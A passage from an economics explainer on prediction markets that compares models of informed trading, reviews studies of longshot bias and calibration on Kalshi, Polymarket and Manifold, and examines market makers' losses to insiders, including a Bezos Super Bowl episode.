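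The example generously assumes that every informed trader learns the contract's exact value. Dridi and Germain also solve the case in which each trader's information has an independent error. If those errors vary as much as the contract's value, then by the same arithmetic two informed traders enter at the lower level of casual betting and their trades reveal 40% of the uncertainty. At the higher level, five enter and reveal 62.5%. The forecasts are less accurate than in the example, but more casual betting still improves them.

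The effect doesn't require a growing number of people either. In Viswanathan (2026), a single trader chooses how much to learn, and learns less when information costs more or when casual trading is less volatile. Traders can also change when they trade. In a 1988 model by Admati and Pfleiderer, described in Smith's notes, people who trade for reasons other than information bunch together at times when their orders move the price least, and informed traders trade then too.

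All of this assumes that people can choose what to find out, as a modeller does when deciding whether to spend a week on the Senate race in Maine or a tennis tournament. A soldier on a secret mission or a cameraman on a reality show gets information through the job, so more betting on *Survivor* does not increase the number of cameramen who know the result. Kyle's original model fits secrets of this kind better, and extra casual money mostly makes the secret worth more to its holder. *ForesightFlow* compiled eight publicly documented episodes of suspected insider trading, in markets with volumes from $148,000 to $2.57 billion, and found no concentration in the busiest markets. That is roughly what one would expect if people learn secrets by accident, but eight cases that happened to become public are weak evidence of any pattern.

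### Why anyone takes the other side

Casual bettors also give informed traders someone to trade with. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proves that private information never leads to a trade that anyone strictly prefers to not trading if three conditions hold. Nobody needs to trade for insurance or a similar reason, all the traders agree on how to interpret new evidence, and everyone knows that everyone else is reasoning carefully, knows that they know it, and so on. Under these conditions, the other side's willingness to bet is a sign that the bet is a bad one.

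Their example involves two people and an even-money bet on an event. The chance of the event depends on a hidden state with five possible values, and each person has only partial information about its value.

| State | Probability of the state | Chance of YES in that state | The buyer of YES can tell it is | The seller can tell it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
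| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the true state is 3. The buyer calculates that YES has a two-thirds chance and the seller calculates the same for NO, so both are eager to bet, although the chances are really even. If both were naive, they would make the bet.

Careful people would not make this bet. The seller would refuse in state 1, where he knows that YES is likely. So if the buyer sees "1 or 2" and the seller is willing, she can conclude that the state is 2, where YES is a bad bet, and she refuses. She also refuses in state 5. The seller can follow this reasoning, so if he sees "4 or 5" and the buyer is willing, he knows the state is 4 and refuses too. That leaves only state 3, an even bet at even odds, which anyone slightly averse to risk would refuse.

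A prediction market with busy trading must therefore break one of the conditions. Hedgers break the first because they want insurance, and gamblers break it because they enjoy betting. Other traders trust their own reading of the news more than that of the person betting against them. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* treats such differences in belief as the main way to explain speculation that the theorem rules out. The theorem does not specify how many of these hedgers, gamblers and other traders a market needs. Without them, the insider has nobody to bet against and so no reason to place orders that could move the price.

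Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, describe a similar difficulty that arises when information costs money. If the price revealed everything that informed traders know, nobody would pay for information, because they could learn it from the price. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing and it would be worth paying again. So a market without noise has no stable outcome, and prices can only be partly efficient, because informed traders must be able to profit from some remaining error to cover the cost of their information.

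Their model gives a different answer from the table of entrants above about what happens when noise increases. Traders choose whether to pay for a signal. They dislike risk, and each one is too small to move the price. In the resulting balance, the price reflects a share of the signal equal to

1 − (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

where a measures how much traders dislike risk, c is the cost of the signal, and n is its quality (the variance in value that the signal explains, divided by the variance that it doesn't). If n = 1 and ac = 0.1, the share is 78%. The amount of noise does not appear. More noise makes the price harder to read, which makes the signal more valuable, which leads more traders to buy it, until the price is exactly as informative as before.

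The two results differ because the models differ in what an extra informed trader gains. Grossman and Stiglitz's traders gain only by knowing more than others can infer from the price, so they stop entering once the price is as informative as it was before casual betting increased. In the Kyle model with entry, profits also grow with the volume of casual betting, so people keep entering beyond that point. In both models, casual betting doesn't make prices less accurate as long as enough people can buy the information and act on it.

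### When the price is an average of opinions

In the other account, traders hold fixed opinions and have limited money, and there are no market makers who learn from orders. The price settles where buying matches selling. The economist Charles Manski worked out a simple version in 2006, and Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that year with a version in which traders are more cautious.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz's central case assumes that traders have logarithmic utility, so they care about percentage changes in wealth and never risk everything. A trader with wealth W who believes the event has probability q buys W(q − p) / (p(1 − p)) contracts at price p. If q is below p, the number is negative and the trader bets on NO. Purchases and sales have to balance, which happens only when the price equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

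Suppose the traders in a market have $10,000. Casual bettors hold $9,000 of it and believe that an event has a 30% chance of happening. An insider holds the other $1,000 and believes, correctly, that the chance is 95%. The price is the average of these beliefs weighted by money, 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 95, or 36.5 cents. The insider has spent $921 on about 2,500 contracts and raised the price by 6.5 cents. For the price to reach 80 cents, people who share his belief would need to hold about 77% of the money.

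In Manski's version, traders care only about expected profit and stake all their money, and the insider has no effect on the price. If it rose above 30 cents, the casual bettors would put their whole $9,000 into NO, far more than he could match, so the price stays at 30 cents. It rises only when insiders hold more than 30% of the money, and from then on the price in cents equals their percentage share, so they need 80% of the money to bring it to 80 cents. Manski's broader point was that a price needn't equal the traders' average belief. Under his assumptions, a price of 50 cents is consistent with an average belief anywhere between 25% and 75%.

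Kyle's market makers would have treated a stranger staking 92% of his wealth on YES as evidence for YES and raised the price. The casual bettors here see the order and take the other side without changing their beliefs, like the naive bettors in Milgrom and Stokey's example. Whether real casual bettors behave like this depends partly on how much attention they pay, and it probably varies a lot between someone who backs his own team on a Sunday and someone who follows a geopolitical market all day.

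An average of opinions can also slowly correct itself. If the event happens, the insider's $1,000 grows to about $2,600, and he now holds 26% of the money. If the same disagreement arose again, the price would be 47 cents instead of 36.5. After enough bets, the people who are usually right hold more of the money, and the price moves toward their estimates. This works for skilled traders, who can bet on hundreds of events, but much less well for someone with one secret, who can use it only once. It also works only while the losers don't bring in fresh money, as casual bettors with salaries do every month.

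### Traders who know better and stay out

Even people with plenty of money may decline to correct a wrong price. In a 1990 model by Bradford De Long and three colleagues, the price of an asset depends partly on the mood of noise traders. An arbitrageur (someone who profits by trading against mistaken prices) who bets against an overpriced asset can lose heavily if it becomes more overpriced and they have to close the bet before the mood passes. Knowing this, arbitrageurs take smaller positions, and the price stays wrong. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* (Brown and Yang, 2018) contrasts this view with the argument that nobody would collect information without noise traders, and describes the two as competing reasons why a small market might do better or worse than a large one.

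The danger in De Long's model is weaker for event contracts than for shares, because an event contract pays a fixed amount once the event is decided. A trader who buys NO at 60 cents and watches it fall to 40 still gets $1 if the event doesn't happen. As long as the full stake is locked up, nobody can force him out early. Trading on margin would bring the danger back, because a trader may have to add cash or close the position when the price moves against him.

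But locking up the stake also has a cost. Betting against longshots that sell for 5 cents and deserve 2, as in the earlier example, returns 2.8% on average after Kalshi's fee. That is excellent if the contract pays out next week, but if it takes a year, a savings account at 4% does better unless the exchange pays interest on the stake. One loss also wipes out the profit from about twenty wins. A 3-cent error in a market on next year's election can therefore last for months, even when the traders who could correct it know about it.

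A distant payout can also change what traders choose to learn. Smith's notes describe a 1992 model by Froot, Scharfstein and Stein in which traders who plan to sell soon look for information that others are about to discover, since only that will move the price before they sell. They can all end up studying the same thing, even if it has no bearing on the outcome. On a prediction market, a trader whose contract pays out in a year may gain more from predicting next week's poll than from working out who will win.

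### The conditions that decide between the accounts

Informed traders' money matters most when casual betting grows. In the example with two informed traders and a σu of 10,000, the price resolved two thirds of the uncertainty. If casual betting doubles and new informed traders can enter, the share rises to four fifths and the forecast improves. If nobody can enter and the two informed traders can't afford larger orders, the share falls to one third and the forecast gets worse, because the same informed orders are mixed with twice as much casual betting.

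Noise can also make prices less accurate when informed traders are risk-averse. In Kyle's model, noise does not reduce accuracy because the insider doubles his bet when the crowd doubles. Kyle points out that a risk-averse insider would not do this, so the result would no longer hold. In the models that Vives reviews, where informed traders are risk-averse, more noise makes prices converge on the truth more slowly. Someone who stakes their savings on a single secret is likely to be risk-averse, and a trading firm with thousands of positions much less so.

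A position cap limits a trader much like a shortage of money does. The lone insider in the earlier example wanted 10,000 contracts at about 60 cents, or $6,000, well below the $25,000 limit that Kalshi often sets. In a market with ten times as much casual betting, he would want to stake $60,000, and that cap would hold him to $25,000. Iowa's $500 limit would restrict him in both markets. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) compared several experimental prediction markets and found that where traders had little money relative to the cost of moving the price, their trades moved it only part of the way toward what they believed.

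In a market that works by averaging traders' opinions, a cap on how much each person can bet gives those opinions more equal weight in the price. This makes the forecast worse if the biggest accounts belong to people who know more, and better if they belong to rich enthusiasts.

The remaining condition is whether casual bettors make the same mistake. Suppose a hundred bettors with equal stakes each misjudge a chance by about ten points. If their errors are independent, the average is off by about one point. If they all overrate the home team by five points, the average is off by five no matter how many more of them join. Kyle's model excludes this problem by assuming that casual orders are random. It can handle a shared mistake that market makers know about, because they subtract the expected buying before inferring anything from total orders. But when a shared mistake surprises them, they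 treat the extra buying as a sign of information and raise the price. If the price rises one cent per thousand contracts bought, 5,000 unexpected purchases by fans raise it by five cents.

### What to look for in the data

These conditions vary from market to market, even on one exchange. A contract on the next Federal Reserve decision attracts professional money and pays out within weeks, while a novelty contract on a celebrity may attract no professionals and little money. The accounts do make different predictions, which researchers can test with data.

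| What researchers can observe | Kyle's model, with people free to buy information | Limited money and fixed opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of all contracts sold at the same price | Match the price on average | Miss it repeatedly, in the direction of the crowd's mistake |
| Price after heavy buying without news | No tendency to fall back | Tends to fall back |
| More casual betting | Smaller price impact and a better forecast | Price moves closer to casual opinion |
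| Large bet by a well-informed but poor trader | Price moves as for any order of that size | Price moves little |

The prediction in the first row is the easiest to test. Kyle's market makers set each price at the contract's expected value, so nobody without private information can profit from a pattern such as overpriced longshots. If a simple rule based on public prices makes money after fees, the market makers are failing to correct the crowd, because they lack the money or don't think it's worth tying up. Finding no such rule is weaker evidence for Kyle than finding one is against him, since there would also be no such rule if the crowd had no shared mistakes.

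The effect of the number of bettors on price accuracy is harder to measure. Comparing busy and quiet markets can mislead in either direction, because bad prices attract traders and because busy markets tend to cover different events, which may be easier or harder to predict. Brown and Yang compared betting on the same London tennis tournament in years with and without a major football tournament, which draws bettors away for reasons unrelated to tennis prices. Tennis prices were less accurate in the years with football. That fits the idea that a crowd's losses pay informed traders for their information, but it would also fit if prices average bettors' opinions and the average improves with more people.

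Bossaerts and colleagues try to separate those two possibilities by looking at individual traders. Under averaging, everyone contributes a little to the forecast, whereas under Kyle's model a few people contribute nearly all of it and should be recognizable by how they trade. An informed trader buys again when the price drifts away from his estimate and stops when it returns, but a casual bettor's orders don't follow this pattern. However, one participant in their main market traded like an informed trader on 64 questions and not on 42 others, so a trader's record on one topic is little help in predicting whether he will be informed on the next.

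## Where casual bettors leave errors in prices

Contracts bought for 5 cents on Kalshi pay out less than 5% of the time, which would not happen if enough skilled traders were ready to correct the crowd. Economists call this overpricing of unlikely outcomes longshot bias and have studied it at racetracks since the 1940s. Its size on prediction markets depends on the subject, how far in the future the outcome is and, to a surprising degree, how researchers average their results.

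### Cheap contracts on Kalshi

*Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) uses prices for 46,282 YES contracts on 12,403 events, from Kalshi's opening in 2021 to April 2025. It excludes contracts with less than $1,000 of trading and markets open for less than a day. For each contract, the data include the last price before the market closed and the last price at each 24-hour interval before that, for up to ten days if trading went back that far. Including the NO side of every trade, this gave about 314,000 prices, two thirds of which were either at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents.

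Events with higher prices were more likely to happen, and the average error shrank as the close approached. But people who bought at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. The average contract lost about 20% before fees. After fees, takers lost 31.5% on average and makers lost 9.6%. Takers paid fees that makers didn't, accepted worse prices, and bought more of the cheapest contracts. Makers who bought cheap contracts also lost money on them.

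The 20% loss is an average that gives every contract equal weight regardless of its price, which makes the pricing error look much larger than it is. If a 5-cent YES contract pays out 3% of the time, its buyer loses 40% on average. The buyer of the matching 95-cent NO contract, which pays out 97% of the time, gains 2.1% on average. The average of the two returns is −19%, even though the price is off by only two percentage points and the NO buyer gains the same 2 cents, on average, that the YES buyer loses.

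Kalshi's price grid inflates the percentage losses further. Prices in this period were in whole cents, with a minimum of 1 cent, so a contract with a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying out cost at least ten times its value. A buyer at 1 cent loses 90% on average, although the price is off by only 0.9 percentage points.

A second study of Kalshi found a smaller error. Jonathan Becker, in *The Microstructure of Wealth Transfer in Prediction Markets* (2026), analysed 72.1 million trades and found that 5-cent contracts won 4.18% of the time, so buyers lost about 16% on average. The line Bürgi and colleagues fitted to their data implies that a 5-cent YES contract wins about 3.4% of the time. Part of the gap may arise because a sample of trades gives busy markets most of the weight, whereas Bürgi and colleagues weight quiet and busy markets equally.

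Heavier trading did not remove the bias. Bürgi and colleagues sorted contracts into five groups by volume and found it in all five. It was strongest in the group with the least trading, but it did not shrink steadily as volume rose across the other four. The bias was weaker in the first months of 2025 than in 2024, possibly because traders were starting to exploit it.

Even a small error in the crowd's average belief can produce these losses. Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which traders disagree about an event's chance and their average belief lies 9% of the way from the true chance to 50%. An event with a 5% chance then gets an average belief of about 9%. With moderate disagreement and Kalshi's fees added, the model reproduces the losses of both makers and takers. If traders disagree but are right on average, the model predicts that makers profit most on the cheapest contracts, but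 in the data they lose money on them. The model treats the shared error as a misjudgment, but people who simply enjoy long odds, as lottery players do, would probably produce similar prices.

### A taste for longshots or a taste for YES

Most event contracts end in NO, including 74% of settled yes-or-no markets on Polymarket (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026, *Whether Is Not When*). Most cheap contracts are therefore YES contracts, so YES bias, a habit of buying YES, can easily be mistaken for a taste for longshots. Cheap NO contracts show the difference. A 5-cent NO contract is overpriced if people overpay for any longshot, but underpriced if they overpay for YES, because the matching YES contract at 95 cents is then too expensive.

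If Kalshi prices had only a longshot bias, YES contracts would be too expensive below about 50 cents and too cheap above it. In the regressions in Bürgi and colleagues' paper, the switch from too expensive to too cheap comes at 51 cents for all subjects together, 45 cents for financial contracts and about 87 cents for politics. For entertainment there is no switch, so YES was too expensive at every price. The estimates for politics and entertainment are imprecise, so their crossing points are only approximate. But they suggest that Kalshi prices reflect both a longshot bias and a habit of buying YES, and that the habit is stronger in subjects people follow for fun. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) reports the same habit in 41.6 million Kalshi trades and finds that the makers who sell to these buyers earn part of their income from it.

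Studies of Polymarket have reached different conclusions about longshot bias. In *Exploring Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025), Felix Reichenbach and Martin Walther examined more than 124 million trades and found that traders bought too much YES and too much of the default option, but found no general longshot bias. Reichenbach told Investment Officer that the platform's prices are good estimates of probabilities. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which sorts contracts into ten price groups, finds the classic longshot bias, with losses on cheap contracts and gains on expensive ones.

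*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) shows that the same longshot purchases can appear to lose or make money, depending on how their returns are averaged. In a dataset of 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026, purchases below 10 cents, if held to the end, would have lost 19.3% with every dollar weighted equally and 6.3% with every market weighted equally, but gained 4.1% with every event weighted equally. (An event is a group of related markets, such as the separate contracts on each candidate in one election.) Longshot returns tended to be worse in events split into many markets and in those that attracted the most longshot money.

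The dollar-weighted loss is also very uncertain because a few big events dominate it, and its margin of error runs from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. In probability terms, the average error is below a quarter of a percentage point in all three versions. The dollar figure is the relevant one for how much bettors lose on longshots, but it is fairly safe to read a typical 5% price on Polymarket as a 5% chance.

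Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also could not trace the losses to one kind of trading. Longshot bets lost money in markets with and without much earlier trading, and the loss was largest, at 28.7% of the money spent, where earlier trading was heaviest. Buyers lost money whether they posted their own offers or accepted someone else's. Accounts that habitually bought longshots did about as badly as everyone else who bought them, so the losses don't come from a small group of habitual buyers.

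### The same price in different subjects

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compares subject areas using 64.7 million Kalshi trades and 288.7 million Polymarket trades up to the end of 2025. It converts each price into odds and estimates the power b to which the odds must be raised to match the results. If b is 1, prices are accurate, and if b is above 1, they are too close to 50 cents, so favorites are too cheap and longshots too expensive. For political contracts on Kalshi between two days and a week before the close, b was 1.83. At that value, a price of 70 cents, or odds of 2.33, corresponds to corrected odds of 4.7 and a chance of about 83%.

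The table applies the same calculation to Le's other estimates for Kalshi. The figures are approximate because they omit a separate adjustment for any general tilt toward YES or NO.

| Subject | Chance behind a 70-cent price, 12–24 hours before the close | 2–7 days before | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| Crypto | 70% | 72% | 76% |
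| Finance | 70% | 71% | 73% |
| Weather | 68% | 73% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 68% | 71% | 69% |

Sports prices are close to right in the last week even though sports attract huge numbers of casual bettors, so casual money evidently doesn't make prices inaccurate by itself. Le argues that traders converge on the same estimate because scores, injuries and player statistics are public and easy to measure. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found no longshot bias in Polymarket's sports contracts, though they found a clear one in politics and crypto.

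Becker finds large errors in sports and entertainment and small ones in finance. The sports result conflicts with Le's, partly because the two define error differently. Becker measures errors by subject as takers' losses to makers. Takers pay the spread whichever way they trade, and an average over all trades hides that cost. Prices in a sports market can therefore forecast well while its casual customers steadily lose money.

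For the contracts in the table that are furthest from payout, part of the pull toward 50% may reflect the cost of locking up a stake rather than a mistake. Bürgi and colleagues cite earlier work by Page and Clemen that explains the longshot bias in distant contracts this way. That cost can't explain why political prices are still too close to 50% on the last day.

Weather contracts have the opposite error close to the outcome. In the final hour, a 70-cent weather contract had only about a 64% chance of paying out. Le suspects that traders move prices too far in response to forecasts.

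### How firm the political finding is

Political prices were by far the worst calibrated in Le's data, with an average gap between price and outcome of 11.7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 in finance and weather and 0.8 in sports. They were squeezed toward the middle on Polymarket too, where b averaged 1.45. Le suggests that committed partisans on both sides keep them there. This is close to the average-of-opinions account, in which no market maker treats a stranger's large order as evidence.

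Larger trades were made at less accurate prices. Among Kalshi's political trades, b was 1.19 for purchases of a single contract and 1.74 for purchases of more than 100. One would expect the reverse from Kyle's model, in which bigger orders come disproportionately from informed traders. The evidence from Polymarket is weaker, because the gap there was about half as large and Le could not rule out a gap of zero after allowing for the fact that trades in one market share one outcome. He could date Polymarket trades only to within about three hours, so he has no reliable estimates for the final hours there.

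The Kalshi figures are less precise than one would expect from tens of millions of trades. Le calculates that about half of the variation in b across subjects, horizons and trade sizes is statistical noise. He groups the contracts that belong to one event, but many political contracts depend on the same few election nights, and races in different states can all surprise people in the same direction. The squeeze was strongest in contracts on the Electoral College. If favorites happened to do well throughout one or two elections, b would be above 1 even if prices were sensible. Data from several more elections would therefore be more useful than data from several million more trades.

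A squeezed price can still be the best forecast available. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared markets with poll-based models in the 2024 US elections. Kalshi was more accurate than every such model in the state and Senate races, but not in individual House districts, where its contracts ran for only six days and attracted little money.

### The last ten minutes of a game

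Sports prices become inaccurate in the last minutes of games. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) studied 23 million Kalshi trades on professional basketball, baseball and hockey games in the spring of 2026. Prices matched results closely between four hours and half an hour before the end of a game. In the last ten minutes, hockey contracts priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never won.

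Moshrefi suggests that people with losing bets panic and overpay for the other team as insurance. That seems wrong, because panic buying would make the leading team too expensive, and in these data it is too cheap. The data better fit an effect that Lionel Page found on InTrade, an older exchange, where bettors kept overpaying for losing teams in the last 15 minutes. He named it after the baseball player Yogi Berra, who said "it ain't over till it's over".

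Moshrefi's way of counting time may also create part of the effect. Moshrefi counts the ten minutes back from when the game actually ended, which nobody knew at the time. To win, a hockey team that is a goal down with five minutes left usually has to equalize and then score in overtime, which delays the end of the game. Many of the trailing teams that recovered therefore drop out of the last ten minutes, while those that lost stay in. Counting from the scheduled end of play would avoid this.

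### Disease forecasts and personal goals

On some subjects, few people with good information seem to trade. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, compared Polymarket's contracts on US flu hospitalizations with FluSight, a project in which research groups send weekly forecasts to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Across 16 weekly markets from January to May 2026, Polymarket scored in the bottom quarter of the individual FluSight models and did worse than their combined forecast. When Dudley and Magdaleno mixed the combined forecast with the market price, the mixture with the best Brier score gave the market no weight.

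Measles had no comparable expert project, so the market was compared with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates a series from its own past. ARIMA's forecasts were more accurate than the market's in every month from January to April 2026, although traders could see the same case counts and also read the news.

Traders in the flu markets bet on some impossible outcomes. The contracts concerned the season's cumulative hospitalization rate, which cannot fall, yet in the first market traders put 7.8% of the probability on values below the rate already published. Anyone could have bet against those outcomes without risk, but these markets traded only $15,000 to $25,000 a week, too little to interest a professional firm. The share on impossible values fell to about 1% within a few weeks but did not reach zero.

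The sample covers one platform and less than one flu season, so the exact ranking could change. Dudley and Magdaleno argue that their method favors the market because its later prices reflect data that the models didn't have. But they average each market's score over its whole life, so if a market opened before the models submitted their forecasts, its early prices count against it. The impossible prices are errors regardless of the sample or the scoring method.

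On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, users open markets on their own goals, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday, and others trade on the answer. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, examined 6,150 of these markets. The final prices averaged 49.4%, but 45.0% of the goals came true, an overstatement of 4.4 points. For markets on outside events, the overstatement was 0.9 points. Part of this difference arises because the two kinds of market tend to end at different prices. Among markets at the same price, the difference was 2.2 points.

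The overpricing appeared within a day of trading even when the person with the goal never placed a bet, so that person didn't cause it. On an ordinary question, such as whether a company will launch a product by June, early traders sold the price down toward the rate at which such things usually happen. They mostly didn't do this for questions about somebody's plans. Questions about outcomes the person would not want, such as falling ill, were not overpriced. This suggests that traders felt goodwill toward the person, or at least took stated plans at face value. Traders who had dealt with the person before picked winners no more often than strangers did.

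Much of the correction came late and from the goal-setter, the one person who knew how the goal was going. The goal-setter's orders accounted for 38% of the price's movement toward the outcome, compared with 9% for the creators of markets on outside events. In the terms used for Kalshi, the goal-setter is an insider who also controls the result, and an exchange that barred such people from trading would lose their corrections. With play money, though, nobody has a strong reason to correct a friend's optimism, and real stakes might change that.

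Adjusting these prices with a formula learned from earlier markets improved the forecasts by only 1.5%. The prices were slightly too high, but the larger problem was that they poorly distinguished the people who would succeed from those who would not.

### Misleading the reader or costing the bettor

A loss per dollar and an error in percentage points can rank the same mistakes in quite different orders.

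| Contract | Error in the price | Average loss to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, under 10 cents, every dollar counted equally (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe) | 0.2 points | 19% |
| Kalshi, 5 cents (Becker) | 0.8 points | 16% |
| Kalshi, YES at 5 cents (Bürgi and colleagues, fitted line) | 1.6 points | 31% |
| Manifold, personal goals (Chen and colleagues) | 4.4 points | 9%, in play money |
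| Kalshi, politics at 30 cents, 2–7 days before the close (Le) | about 13 points | about 43% |

The longshot errors in the top three rows matter a great deal to someone who buys such contracts every week, but hardly at all to a newspaper reader, who would act no differently on a 5% chance than on a 3% chance. Rare disasters are an exception, because an official might reasonably spend several times as much on preparing for an invasion if its chance were 1% rather than 0.2%. The cheapest contracts are least reliable at distinguishing between probabilities this small.

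Errors in parlay prices also mostly cost bettors money. A parlay is a single contract that pays only if several events all happen. A parlay on three independent games priced at 60 cents each has a fair price of 21.6 cents. Moshrefi found that Kalshi's parlays on separate games cost more than the product of the individual games' prices, and that the excess grew with the number of games. The individual prices were accurate, so anyone who wants the combined chance can multiply them instead of using the parlay price.

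If political prices remain too close to 50% in later elections, the error is large enough to mislead readers. People who see a headline giving a candidate a 70% chance a week before the vote would expect an upset nearly twice as often as one happens.

A correct price can mislead people too. Fan and colleagues checked Polymarket prices for 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that did happen, such as military strikes, one day before the first public report of each. The price was at least 50 cents for only 56% of them. The market was right on all 51 scheduled central-bank decisions. The gap doesn't show that casual bettors distorted the geopolitical prices. If a strike has a 20% chance, 20 cents is the correct price, but it still counts as a miss if the strike happens.

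A low price on a contract with a deadline does not show whether traders doubt the event or only the date. On February 21, 2026, a week before the US-Israeli strike on Iran, the contract on a US strike by February 28 cost 20 cents, while the contract on a strike by the end of the year cost 75 cents. A reader who saw only the first price would have concluded that traders thought war was unlikely.

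## Who pays for trading against insiders

An insider in a hurry accepts an offer that is already in the order book, so the person who loses to him is usually the maker who posted it. If makers can't recover those losses from someone else, they will stop posting offers, and insiders and casual bettors will have nobody to trade with.

### More than a spread can cover

In the stock market, other customers pay for market makers' losses to insiders through the spread. A maker buys at the bid, sells at the ask soon afterwards and aims to end up holding nothing. He loses a few cents a share to customers who know more than he does, when the price moves against him before he can sell.

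An event contract exposes a market maker to a much larger loss, as Bartlett and O'Hara explain in their study of Kalshi trades. A maker who sells YES at 57 cents to someone who knows the event will happen loses 43 cents, while he earns about 2 cents from half of a typical spread. He can't easily buy the contracts back, because everyone who knows the outcome wants YES and nobody sells it to him. He can't hedge with another investment either, since no share or futures contract tracks, for example, whether a celebrity will attend a football game.

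Most makers therefore wait for the payout. Bartlett and O'Hara found from Polymarket's public wallet records that makers in single-event markets held 92% of their positions until the event was decided. Many did so even where trading was balanced enough for them to close their positions early.

A maker will keep posting offers only if

s + (1 − α)σ ≥ αℓ

where s is his spread income per contract, α is the share of contracts that informed takers buy, and ℓ is his loss on each of those. The remaining symbol, σ, is his average extra profit on a contract sold to a casual bettor who overpays. (It has nothing to do with the σu of Kyle's model.)

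Suppose first that casual bettors don't overpay, so σ is zero. On a 50-cent contract, ℓ is 50 cents. If 20% of takers are informed, αℓ is 10 cents, so the maker needs a half-spread of 10 cents, buying at 40 and selling at 60. Bartlett and O'Hara observed an average half-spread of about 3 cents on Kalshi, which is enough only if informed takers buy no more than 6% of the contracts.

When a contract's price is near $0 or $1, the spread can't widen enough to cover a market maker's losses to informed traders, even in principle. A maker can't charge more than $1 for a contract worth 90 cents, so the half-spread is at most 10 cents. If he buys YES at around 90 cents from someone who knows that the event won't happen, he loses about 90 cents. Informed takers would drive him out of the market once they made up about 11% of his customers, however cautiously he set his prices.

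Mistakes by casual bettors let a market maker withstand more informed trading. On a 50-cent contract with a 3-cent half-spread, he breaks even when 6% of takers are informed. If casual bettors also overpay by 5 cents on average, he breaks even at 14.5%. To break even at 20%, he needs them to overpay by 8.75 cents.

### Higher profits where secrets are easier to come by

Bartlett and O'Hara compared two kinds of Kalshi market, using 41.6 million trades from the exchange's opening in 2021 to March 11, 2026. The 15,516 single-name markets concern one person or company, such as whether a chief executive will leave or what President Trump will say in a speech, and a handful of people may know the answer in advance. The 462,651 broad-based markets concern things like inflation, stock indices and the price of Bitcoin, which no small group can know. The sample leaves out politics, sports, weather,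 entertainment and parlays, which make up more than 80% of Kalshi's trades.

They measured λ, the price impact, by how far the price moved in each five-minute interval for a given number of contracts that takers bought, net of those they sold. Kalshi records which side the taker was on, so they didn't have to guess. They also converted prices to log odds, because a one-cent move means much more at 5 cents than at 50.

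Price impact was about twice as high in single-name markets as in broad-based ones, and almost none of it reversed afterwards. Among only the most actively traded markets, the gap was about two thirds smaller but still clear.

A high λ can also come from many traders making the same mistake, so they checked orders against outcomes. In single-name markets, a contract bought on the side that eventually won moved the price about 15 times as far as one bought on the losing side. Weather markets had an even higher overall λ than single-name markets, although nobody has inside information about tomorrow's temperature. In those markets, YES paid out 39.7% of the time after heavy one-sided buying of YES and 65.8% of the time after heavy one-sided buying of NO. That fits Le's suspicion that weather traders overreact to forecasts.

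Much of the informed trading in single-name markets may not come from insiders. About 46% of single-name contracts were on what somebody would say in a speech, an earnings call or a press conference. A trader with a faster video feed can win in these markets without inside information.

Makers earned more than twice as much per contract in the markets where price impact was higher.

| | Single-name | Broad-based |
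|---|---|---|
| Contracts on which the maker won | 63.4% | 53.9% |
| Average win | 16.3 cents | 24.2 cents |
| Average loss | 23.1 cents | 26.6 cents |
| Gain from winning more than half the time | +5.31 cents | +2.01 cents |
| Cost of losing more per loss than they earned per win | −3.40 cents | −1.19 cents |
| Profit per contract | 1.91 cents | 0.82 cents |

If single-name makers had won exactly half the time, they would have lost 3.40 cents per contract, because their average loss (23 cents) was larger than their average win (16 cents). They won 13.4 percentage points more often than that, and the extra wins, each replacing a loss, added 5.31 cents per contract.

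This split is weaker evidence than it seems of who was informed. A maker who sells YES at a fair price of 20 cents wins 80% of the time and loses 80 cents when he loses. The same formula gives him a frequency gain of 30 cents and a magnitude loss of 30 cents, although nobody has made a mistake. The sum of the two is what matters, and it was higher in single-name markets because YES buyers overpaid by 4.5 cents in the typical single-name market, compared with 0.2 cents in the typical broad-based one.

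The spread contributed little to the difference. Where fresh quotes were available, half-spreads were only about a cent wider in single-name markets.

### Bezos, Wahlberg and "Warner Bros"

Three of Kalshi's markets from early 2026 show how this works, and how it can fail.

On February 3, 2026, Kalshi opened a market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. The price of YES started at 62 cents and briefly reached 95. The next day takers bought large amounts of NO, and the price of YES fell to about 40 cents. Bezos did not attend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, whose reporting Bartlett and O'Hara cite, his stepson had mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and some fraternity members traded on them.

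Makers lost money on the early NO buying. But casual bettors kept buying YES after the price had dropped, and eventually bought 518,000 contracts at an average of 19 cents. The contracts turned out to be worthless, so the bettors lost about $98,000. Makers as a group kept $29,274 of that money, which leaves roughly $69,000 for everyone who had bought NO.

The leak hurt some casual bettors more than others. Those who bought YES late paid far less than the opening price, because the fraternity members and others had already pushed the price down. Among the makers, those with bids in the book on February 4 took the losses, and others may have collected the profits later in the week.

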